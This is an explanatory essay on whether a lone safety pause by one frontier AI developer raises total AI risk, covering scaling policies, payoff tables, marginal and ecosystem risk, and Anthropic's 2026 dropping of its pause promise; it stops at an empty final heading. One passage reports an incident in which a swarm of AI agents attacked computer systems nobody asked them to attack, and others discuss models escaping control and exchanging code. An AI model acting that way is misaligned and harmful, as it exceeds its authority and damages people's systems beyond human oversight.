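# Whether unilateral safety pauses make ecosystem-level AI risk worse

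## What a safety pause is and why competition matters to it

A safety pause is a decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to stop or delay part of its work on stronger models because it does not yet trust its safeguards. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, face this decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba compete with them. A pause is unilateral when one developer makes it without an agreement that the others will do the same. A law or treaty that binds every developer might halt the same work but have quite different results, because no competitor would carry on.

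The developers mainly fear misuse, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people who built it. Anthropic (2023) named both in the first version of its safety policy, and used "catastrophe" to mean damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Harm of that size would reach people who aren't customers of the company responsible. A developer that pauses may therefore make its own models safer, but it remains exposed, like everyone else, to the models of companies that continue.

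### What a developer can pause

A "pause" can mean several things. A developer can delay training a more capable model. It can train the model but keep its own staff from using it, or use it internally but not release it to customers. It can also stop research into making models more capable while continuing safety research.

These actions guard against different dangers. Anthropic separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from possessing one. Holding back a release does little to reduce containment risks, such as thieves stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough hardware can run) or the model escaping while staff are using it.

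*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a language model that could coach a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. In this example, if the developer cannot reliably stop users from getting that help, it has to keep the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it cannot protect the model's weights from theft, it has to secure them as well as it can and stop developing more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

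Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and is married to the company's president, described a much fuller stop in *We're Not Ready* (2023). If everyone shared his views, he wrote, regulation would halt all general improvement of AI beyond the current state of the art, along with the algorithmic research and additional chip production that support it. Work would continue on narrower problems, such as making models harder to trick into breaking their rules. He had in mind a worldwide halt and was much less sure about partial ones, since the people most worried about the risks might drop out of the field while the less worried raced ahead.

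Different kinds of pause also affect a company's competitive position differently. If it withholds a release, it loses sales, but it can still use the new model to write code and run experiments, so its research need not slow down much. If it stops training or capability research, its progress slows relative to its competitors'. In 2026, Anthropic paused some model launches, delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in capability research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

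The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the model, the six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because research continued in the meantime. Lifland thought that estimate was a little low. The 14-day wait had a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over the research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

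### Scaling policies and the promise to wait

In 2023, developers began to write down when they would pause, in documents that most now call responsible scaling policies, safety frameworks or something similar. A scaling policy is a developer's published set of rules on what safeguards, reports or delays apply as its models grow more capable. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped originate the idea. It wanted each policy to state which model abilities the developer could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point continuing would be too dangerous.

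The central device is the if-then commitment, which *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives in general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. In Karnofsky's example, the capability, which he calls a tripwire, is giving a malicious person interactive advice good enough that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model reaches the tripwire may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Karnofsky adds that a developer unable to meet these conditions would probably have to stop development before the model reached the tripwire, when tests showed it getting close.

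Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous models soon could sign the same commitment as people who thought such models would never arrive. The second group thought the commitment would require little of them beyond the testing.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict requirements, and promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet those requirements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. OpenAI would release only models whose risk after safeguards scored "medium" or below, and would further develop only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind's policy was more flexible. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put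 deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols such as better early-warning tests.

METR thought that a policy might commit its developer to pause indefinitely, because adequate protection against the most extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might require advances in basic science. It also recognized that scaling policies could fail to reduce risk, or even increase it, if careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not, so it suggested including an exception for that case.

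On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its reason, as Williams and Freund explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that a company slowing down alone would fall behind less responsible ones. (Many readers had taken the promise as unconditional, although earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause in a footnote.) In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole field to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wanted pacing, which means developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still held, in *We Must Pace the Frontier,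 Part 2* (2026), that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise is consistent with its chief executive's call for a collective slowdown depends on how much a lone pause differs from a shared one.

### Two games between two developers

A payoff table from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show the difference compactly. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to pause or to race, meaning to develop as fast as they can. Each cell of the table gives a number for how good that outcome is for each developer, counting everything the developer cares about, with A's number first. For now, only the ranking of the numbers matters.

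The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same numbers to depict the case for racing, which it rejects.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

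Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but racing ahead of a paused competitor is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would end up with a system it could not control.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better to pause if B pauses (3 against 2), but still does better to race if B races (2 against 0). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In the traditional story, two hunters can catch a stag together and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who tries for the stag without the other's help gets nothing.

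A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race. Mutual pausing is not an equilibrium because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing while the other pauses. The assurance game has two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race.

In both tables, a developer's payoff drops from 2 to 0 if it pauses while the other races. In an assurance game, two developers that trusted each other to pause would do so and stay paused without enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still have a reason to break an agreement to pause, so an outside measure, such as a common rule with penalties, would first have to change the payoffs.

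*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general condition under which A should pause when its expected payoff from pausing is higher than its expected payoff from racing. Applying it requires treating the payoffs as real quantities. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. In the assurance game above, pausing gives A an expected payoff of 3*p* and racing gives it 2 whatever B does, so A should pause only if *p* is above two-thirds. If pausing alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no probability is high enough to justify pausing. The paper identifies five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies: more trust, a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other's restraint, and a worse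 result when nobody holds back.

### Which table fits

Which of these games the developers are playing depends on how dangerous the models are and what the winner of the race would gain. Researchers who have tried to estimate the payoffs disagree. Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. States would race only if they thought the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also make war and loss of control more likely, so the belief that motivates the race also makes it a bad bet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the race on the border between the two games. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters allow and that the winner might not dominate the loser, so they cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for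 mutual racing to 1. A developer whose competitor pauses then does equally well by pausing or racing.

A small change in the risk can also create a dilemma where none existed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose safe or unsafe development each round. Unsafe play earns more in every round, and two unsafe players earn more (2 each) than two safe ones (1 each), so with no danger of disaster both should race. But unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster. Over a whole race, mutual unsafe play earns 68 if nothing goes wrong, while mutual safe play earns 59. With a probability *p* of disaster, the expected value of mutual unsafe play is 68(1 − *p*), which falls below 59 once *p* passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Above that level both players would be better off safe, but each still earns more in any single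 round by being unsafe. In this game, unsafe play endangers only the player who chooses it. A real catastrophe could also strike the careful developer, so pausing alone would protect it less than it does in the game.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing towards superintelligence and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the leader's lead, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system and, above all, how bad losing control of it would be. Both states race when they are level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, but if catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. Other values produce either the assurance game or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The lopsided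 case would worry a leading company thinking of pausing alone, though the model is about states and its numbers are assumptions.

Companies may gain less from coming first than is assumed in the tables. Askell and colleagues pointed out that later entrants to a market often do better than the first, because they can learn from the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle. If that held for frontier AI, a company would lose less by pausing.

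A developer that cared only about the world's safety could still have the payoffs in the first table if it believed the world was safer with itself in the lead. Two developers can also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A would have preferred that both pause, but with B racing, A gets 0 if it pauses and 2 if it races, so it races too.

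## Absolute risk, marginal risk and ecosystem risk

Whether a particular developer's work on AI makes the world safer depends partly on which risk one measures. Absolute risk is the probability that one developer's models cause a catastrophe, whatever other developers do. Ecosystem risk is the probability of a catastrophe from all developers' models together. Marginal risk is the difference between ecosystem risk with one developer's activity and ecosystem risk without it. Each must be measured over a stated period, because a constant danger is more likely to cause a catastrophe over ten years than over one.

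Anthropic's earlier policies aimed to keep absolute risk low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer includes the promise to pause, argues that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

Definitions of these terms vary. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) use "absolute risk" for any total amount of risk and "marginal risk" for any difference from a baseline. The baseline might be a competitor's model, the company's own previous model, human performance on the same task, or the state of the world in an earlier year. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare to give good estimates of absolute probabilities, but a tester can compare two models.

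### Adding up the risks

Suppose three labs have absolute risks of 2, 3 and 5 per cent over some period. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that a failure at one lab makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The world avoids catastrophe only if all three labs do, so the ecosystem risk is

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 9.7 per cent.

If the safest lab stops, its risk disappears and nothing else changes, the total becomes 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or 7.85 per cent. The safest lab's marginal risk is therefore about 1.8 percentage points. This is a little less than its absolute risk of 2 per cent because, in some cases where its models would have caused a catastrophe, another lab's would have caused one anyway. A lab's marginal risk here is p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), the probability that its models cause a catastrophe and no other lab's do.

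When all the labs' risks are low, marginal and absolute risk are nearly equal. When they are high, each lab's marginal risk is much lower than its absolute risk. If three labs each have a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.9 per cent, but each lab's marginal risk is only 0.9 percentage points, because the other two would almost certainly cause a catastrophe without it. If ten labs each have a 1 per cent chance, the total is 9.6 per cent, and each lab's marginal risk is again about 0.9 points. So a lab that is very likely to cause a catastrophe can have about the same marginal risk as one that is very unlikely to.

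*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, estimated more roughly that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total. The post's author doubted that dividing an unacceptable risk of extinction by three or ten would make it acceptable, but conceded in a footnote that the true figure could be lower, partly because of the overlap just described and partly because the labs use similar technology, so their risks are not independent. In the extreme case, every lab relies on the same safety method, which has a 5 per cent chance of failing for all of them at once. Ecosystem risk is then 5 per cent and every lab's marginal risk is zero.

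### Hazard

A single probability leaves out timing, which matters when the decision is about delay. Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing labs, adds up the hazard over time to get a cumulative hazard *H*, then converts it to a probability using *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. The probability is lower than 12 per cent because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened before then.

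Independent hazards add across labs as well as across months. The three labs with risks of 2, 3 and 5 per cent have cumulative hazards of about 0.020, 0.030 and 0.051. These sum to 0.102, which corresponds to a combined risk of 9.7 per cent. Without the safest lab, the sum is 0.082 and the combined risk is 7.85 per cent, as before.

Measuring risk in hazards has the advantage that a lab's contribution doesn't depend on how dangerous other labs are. A lab with a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has a cumulative hazard of 2.3, and a lab with a 1 per cent chance has one of 0.01.

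Hazard also describes a pause more realistically. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Pausing capability research stops a lab's step hazard, but its state hazard continues and falls only as the lab's safety research progresses. So a real pause removes less of a lab's risk than in the three-lab example.

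Delay can add risk in this model. A slower lab reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at that level. If all the risk came from having models in use, and were the same at every capability level, slowing down would only lengthen exposure to it.

### Three ways harm can arise

The sum above treats each lab's models as a separate source of danger, which suits loss of control fairly well. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the probability. They add that several escaped models might be worse than the sum of their separate risks, since they could exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. Ordinary accidents, such as bad health advice, also tend to become more common as more people use poorly guarded models.

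Misuse can work differently. Suppose the only danger is a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, knows every model on the market and will choose the least guarded one. Suppose also that 2, 3 and 5 per cent are now the chances that this person succeeds with each lab's model. Ecosystem risk is 5 per cent, the largest of the three. If the safest lab withdraws its model, ecosystem risk is still 5 per cent, so that lab's marginal risk is zero. The lab could also weaken its safeguards until its figure reached 5 per cent without changing ecosystem risk. Only the riskiest lab can reduce ecosystem risk by withdrawing its model, which would lower it to 3 per cent.

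This result depends on the attacker knowing about the least guarded model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths may be more useful in combination.

If the attacker's knowledge is imperfect, the safest lab's marginal risk can be positive or negative. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the attacker knows only the safest lab's model. Ecosystem risk is then 4.4 per cent (four-fifths of 5 plus one-fifth of 2). If the lab withdraws its model and an attacker who knew no other gives up, the risk falls to 4 per cent. If that attacker instead finds the least guarded model, the risk rises to 5 per cent. The lab's marginal risk is 0.4 points in the first case and minus 0.6 points in the second, where keeping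 its model available lowers ecosystem risk.

In a third kind of case, the danger depends only on the most capable model. This might happen if the first system powerful enough to escape control, or to stop others from doing so, settled the outcome for everyone. A follower's pause then makes no difference, and the effect of a leader's pause depends on who takes its place. If the middle lab is second, a pause by the leader cuts the risk from 5 to 3 per cent when the leader is the riskiest lab, but raises it from 2 to 3 per cent when the leader is the safest.

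The table gives the results for all three labs, with marginal risks in percentage points.

| How harm arises | Ecosystem risk | Safest lab (2%) | Middle lab (3%) | Riskiest lab (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab's models are a separate danger | 9.7% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| An attacker picks the least guarded model | 5% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The most capable model decides; riskiest lab leads, middle lab second | 5% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
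| The most capable model decides; safest lab leads, middle lab second | 2% | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* worked out a grimmer version of the third case. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe enough not to. The first one built determines the outcome. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 99.2 per cent, and nine-tenths of that gives an 89.28 per cent chance that everyone dies. The figure would be 72 per cent with one developer and 86.4 per cent with two, so the third adds only 2.88 points. The first developer accounts for most of the risk, but once all three are at work, none of them could reduce it much by stopping alone.

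Real risks are a mixture of these cases. A careful lab might add almost nothing to the risk that AI helps terrorists, because worse-guarded models are available, and still add substantially to the risk of losing control of AI. A lab's claim that its marginal risk is small is hard to assess unless the lab says which harm it means.

### What the comparison world contains

Marginal risk compares the actual world with an imagined one, and there is more than one way to imagine it. The examples so far have assumed that the other labs behave the same whether or not one lab stops. If they sped up or slowed down in response, the marginal risk of the lab that stopped would change, and could change sign.

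A lab's marginal risk also depends on whether the comparison includes its past effect on the race. Suppose the founding of the safest lab led the other two to hurry, raising their risks from 2 and 3 per cent to 3 and 5. If the lab had never existed, ecosystem risk would be 4.9 per cent. Measured against that world, the lab's marginal risk is 4.8 points, compared with the 1.8 points it could remove by stopping now. (If its example had instead led the others to adopt better safeguards, the figure would be below 1.8.) The 1.8-point figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to pause today, while the 4.8-point figure is better for judging whether starting the company was a good idea.

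Gan's model gives one reason to think such an effect exists, since each lab races harder when more labs compete for the prize. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis doesn't address this question. It defines the analysis as arguing that its own systems add relatively less risk "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic now, but its earlier choices may still have affected them.

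It also matters whether the comparison includes models that competitors have not built yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that if companies counted their rivals' expected systems, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. If all three labs in the attacker example have a risk of 5 per cent, each has a marginal risk of zero, and improving the safeguards on only one model would achieve nothing. But if all three improved their safeguards to the 2 per cent level, the total would fall to 2 per cent.

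Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

### The earlier debate over open-weight models

Researchers and policymakers argued about the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, before companies applied the idea to pausing. The developer cannot recall such a model or see how people use it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Critics of open release pointed to the harm that people could do with these models. Defenders replied that much of this harm was possible without them.

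*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing how much an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. The steps are to identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. The paper checks seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and finds six incomplete. One study, for instance, had shown that language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

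On the evidence of early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and no developer could stop them. They set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and said the method was not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it did not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody had foreseen.

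Others soon adopted the approach. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, used a version of it in a report on open-weight models, which recommended monitoring the models without restricting them (NTIA, 2024). The following January, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that comparison with models already available contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its open-weight gpt-oss models. A more recent proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), would require the most intensive testing for open releases that surpass the best closed models.

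NTIA counted only the risks that future open models would add to those of models already released, because nobody can take released weights back. That makes it reasonable to treat released models as fixed. But competitors can still decide not to build their future models, and a pause might affect that decision. Even for open-weight models, NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

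### Baselines that rise with each release

The main objection to this use of marginal risk is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the most dangerous model available carries a risk of 0.5 per cent, and each new model is allowed to be a tenth riskier than the last. None of the next 25 releases would add more than half a percentage point, but the twenty-fifth could carry a risk of 5.4 per cent, almost eleven times the starting level.

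*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that using existing models as the baseline is a "slippery slope" that could lead to exponential growth in risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautioned that small increases in risk with successive releases can compound, even if each seems acceptable.

A developer can also keep any single increase below a limit by releasing models more often and in smaller steps. *marginal risk is bs* suggests that a limit on how fast risk may rise would deal with this for a single developer, but not for several. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by about ten points.

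One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The growth in the example above would be obvious against the pre-AI baseline, but against the post-AI baseline each model could look safe while the total risk became unacceptable. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) described the same confusion a year later.

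European transport regulators use a stricter comparison. A French principle whose name means "globally at least as good" requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They feared that AI companies' use of marginal risk would let the least responsible developer set the standard for the rest.

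Developers also have arguments against fixed baselines. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* acknowledges the danger of "risk creep" from marginal assessments, but points out that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI, which a standard frozen in 2023 would miss. It also warns that a developer could fall behind if it alone kept to a strict standard, which is the reason Anthropic later gave for dropping its promise to pause.

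## The argument that a lone pause raises total risk

Anthropic makes its case against pausing alone in one paragraph of its February 2026 policy. In earlier policies, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In the new one, it argued that if one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would then set the field's pace, and a careful company that had fallen behind could no longer do the same safety research or serve the public as well. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

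Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted the remark and noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators stepped in.

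### What the promise was for

Anthropic wanted its first policy to make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and to encourage other companies to write similar policies. When a model reached one of the policy's thresholds, the company also wanted to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It expected that it could not meet the hardest requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those requirements applied.

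In 2026, Anthropic judged that the first two aims had largely succeeded. The policy had pushed it to build filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, for example, and other companies had adopted policies of their own. The effort to persuade governments had gone badly, partly because it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The US government had also turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. In addition, the research organisation RAND had concluded that the strictest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable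 state hackers, was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who had argued for the change for about a year, published a long defence of it on the day the new policy came out. He wrote that he had never meant scaling policies to bring about a voluntary pause. He had wanted them to make companies hurry with safeguards, to try out practices that laws might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to stop.

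Karnofsky thought Anthropic's promise to pause had started to do harm. People inside the company understood its next set of safeguards to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build them that fast without halting development, possibly for years. If staff declared that a model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards before they were ready, the policy would require a halt that badly damaged the company and, in his view, did the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the threshold or that the safeguards would be good enough, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

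Karnofsky also denied that the developers were in a prisoner's dilemma. He believed that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another's pause as an opportunity. In the terms of the earlier tables, these companies race whatever Anthropic does. He expected that a pause by Anthropic would look alarmist, because the company could not prove that its models were dangerous, and would probably make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. He thought a company could argue more credibly for a common rule while it still had a good chance of winning without one.

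### The argument in five premises

Put together, these statements give an argument with five premises:

1. What counts is ecosystem risk.
2. If one developer paused, its rivals would not slow down enough to make the pause worthwhile.
3. The developers that took its place would be less careful.
4. The paused developer would lose much of its power to do safety research and shape policy.
5. These losses would outweigh the danger that the pause removed.

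The claims about lost influence and about rivals' speed and care are empirical, and events could prove them wrong. The premise about ecosystem risk is moral. Someone could accept all of the empirical claims and still hold that a company must not endanger people with its own models, whatever others do.

If each loss is a change in the probability of catastrophe, weighing the losses against the danger is partly arithmetic. But Anthropic also counts lost benefits to the public. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Comparing a dictatorship's gain in power with a one-point change in the risk of catastrophe also requires a moral judgement.

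The argument doesn't need all of its empirical premises. If less careful rivals became dangerous enough, a pause could raise ecosystem risk even if the paused developer kept all its influence. If the paused developer's safety research had been protecting everyone, losing that research might raise the risk even if rivals were just as careful.

However, a lone pause usually has to make something else worse before it can raise total risk. In the example with three labs whose risks are 2, 3 and 5 per cent, if the safest lab stops and the others carry on as before, ecosystem risk falls from 9.7 to 7.85 per cent. The main exception is when only the most capable model matters, because a less careful lab may then take the lead.

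The argument therefore depends largely on whether the rivals really are less careful, and every developer can say that about the others. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compared an openly nationalist call for the United States to race ahead with a thoughtful plan for careful companies to keep their lead. He found them functionally almost the same, since both call for people who consider themselves the good side to build dangerous AI first. If each of the three labs believes that its own risk is 2 per cent and that the others' are higher, all three have the same reason to keep going, but at most one can be right. An outsider thus has little reason to accept a developer's own ranking without evidence about everyone's safeguards, though Anthropic may still be right about its rivals.

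One reader of Karnofsky's defence made the related argument that a developer is cautious only if it acts cautiously, so one that speeds up to match a reckless rival is no longer the cautious one. Amodei's view of risk makes this hard to dismiss. In November, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If that is true, the risk from a careful lab is low only while it makes careful choices, which may include waiting.

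### The break-even point

How much worse would the rivals have to become? Call the three labs' risks over a year *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Suppose the first lab's pause removes all of its risk, the second lab does not react, and the third lab's risk changes from *p*₃ to *q*. Ecosystem risk is higher with the pause if the chance that the world gets through the year safely is lower:

(1 − p₂)(1 − q) < (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

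The second lab's term cancels, which leaves

q > 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9 per cent.

The pause raises total risk only if the third lab's risk rises from 5 per cent to more than 6.9 per cent. Total risk without the pause is 9.7 per cent. With the pause, it is 8.8 per cent if the third lab's risk rises to 6 per cent, and 10.8 per cent if it rises to 8 per cent.

If both rivals respond and their hazards rise in the same proportion, the pause leaves total risk unchanged when each hazard rises by about a quarter, from 3 and 5 per cent to about 3.7 and 6.2 per cent. In general, a pause raises ecosystem risk when it adds more to the rivals' cumulative hazard than it removes from the pausing lab's.

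The same calculation can include lost influence. Suppose the first lab's shared safety research has been cutting the other two labs' hazards by some fraction, and the pause ended that benefit altogether. If the fraction were about one-fifth, this loss alone would cancel the pause's gain, even if the rivals' pace didn't change. A fifth is a lot for one company's published research to achieve, though, and a developer that moved staff from capability research to safety might publish more safety research during a pause.

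### What moves the threshold

The example overstates how much the pause reduces risk, because models already in use would remain dangerous. If they account for half of the first lab's risk, the pause cuts that risk only from 2 to 1 per cent, and the total rises if the third lab's risk passes just 6 per cent.

A pause is more likely to raise total risk if the pausing lab is already very safe, because it has little risk to remove and even a small reaction by its rivals can outweigh the gain. But Anthropic's old promise to pause applied when its safeguards had fallen behind its models' abilities, and by then its risk might have been well above its usual level. If that risk had risen to 6 per cent and a pause removed all of it, the third lab's risk would have to more than double before the pause backfired.

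| Pausing lab's risk without the pause | With the pause | The total rises if the third lab's risk goes from 5% to more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 6.9% |
| 2% | 1% | 6.0% |
| 6% | 0% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 3% | 7.9% |

A defender of Anthropic's position could plausibly reply that rivals building equally capable models would also lack adequate safeguards, so their risks would be higher than in the table too. But that increase would happen whether or not Anthropic paused, and the break-even point depends on how much of the increase the pause causes.

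The threshold can be much lower still for some types of harm. When an attacker picks the least guarded model on the market, the safest lab removes no risk by withdrawing its own model, so its pause is harmful if it increases the worst lab's risk at all. The case against pausing might therefore be good when the concern is biological weapons but poor when it is loss of control.

Length and lead work together. Let *h* be the monthly hazard that the pause removes and *m* its length in months. Suppose the rivals become more dangerous only once one of them has taken the lead. Call the hazard this adds *r* a month, and the number of months it lasts *n*. The pause backfires if

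r × n > h × m.

If the pause is shorter than the developer's lead, no rival overtakes it, *n* is zero, and the pause cannot backfire in this way. If the pause is longer, the damage depends on what happens after it as well as during it. For example, suppose a developer with a four-month lead pauses for six months. If it regains first place as soon as it resumes, a rival leads for two months in the year after the pause begins, and the pause does harm only if *r* is more than three times *h*. If the developer never regains first place, the rival leads for eight months of that year, and the pause does harm if *r* is more than three-quarters of *h*. Rivals might also speed up before they take the lead, or slow down, and either would change the result.

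Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, a pause of a few weeks would often be shorter than the leader's lead, but a stop of several years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy might require, would outlast it.

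### Saving the lead for later

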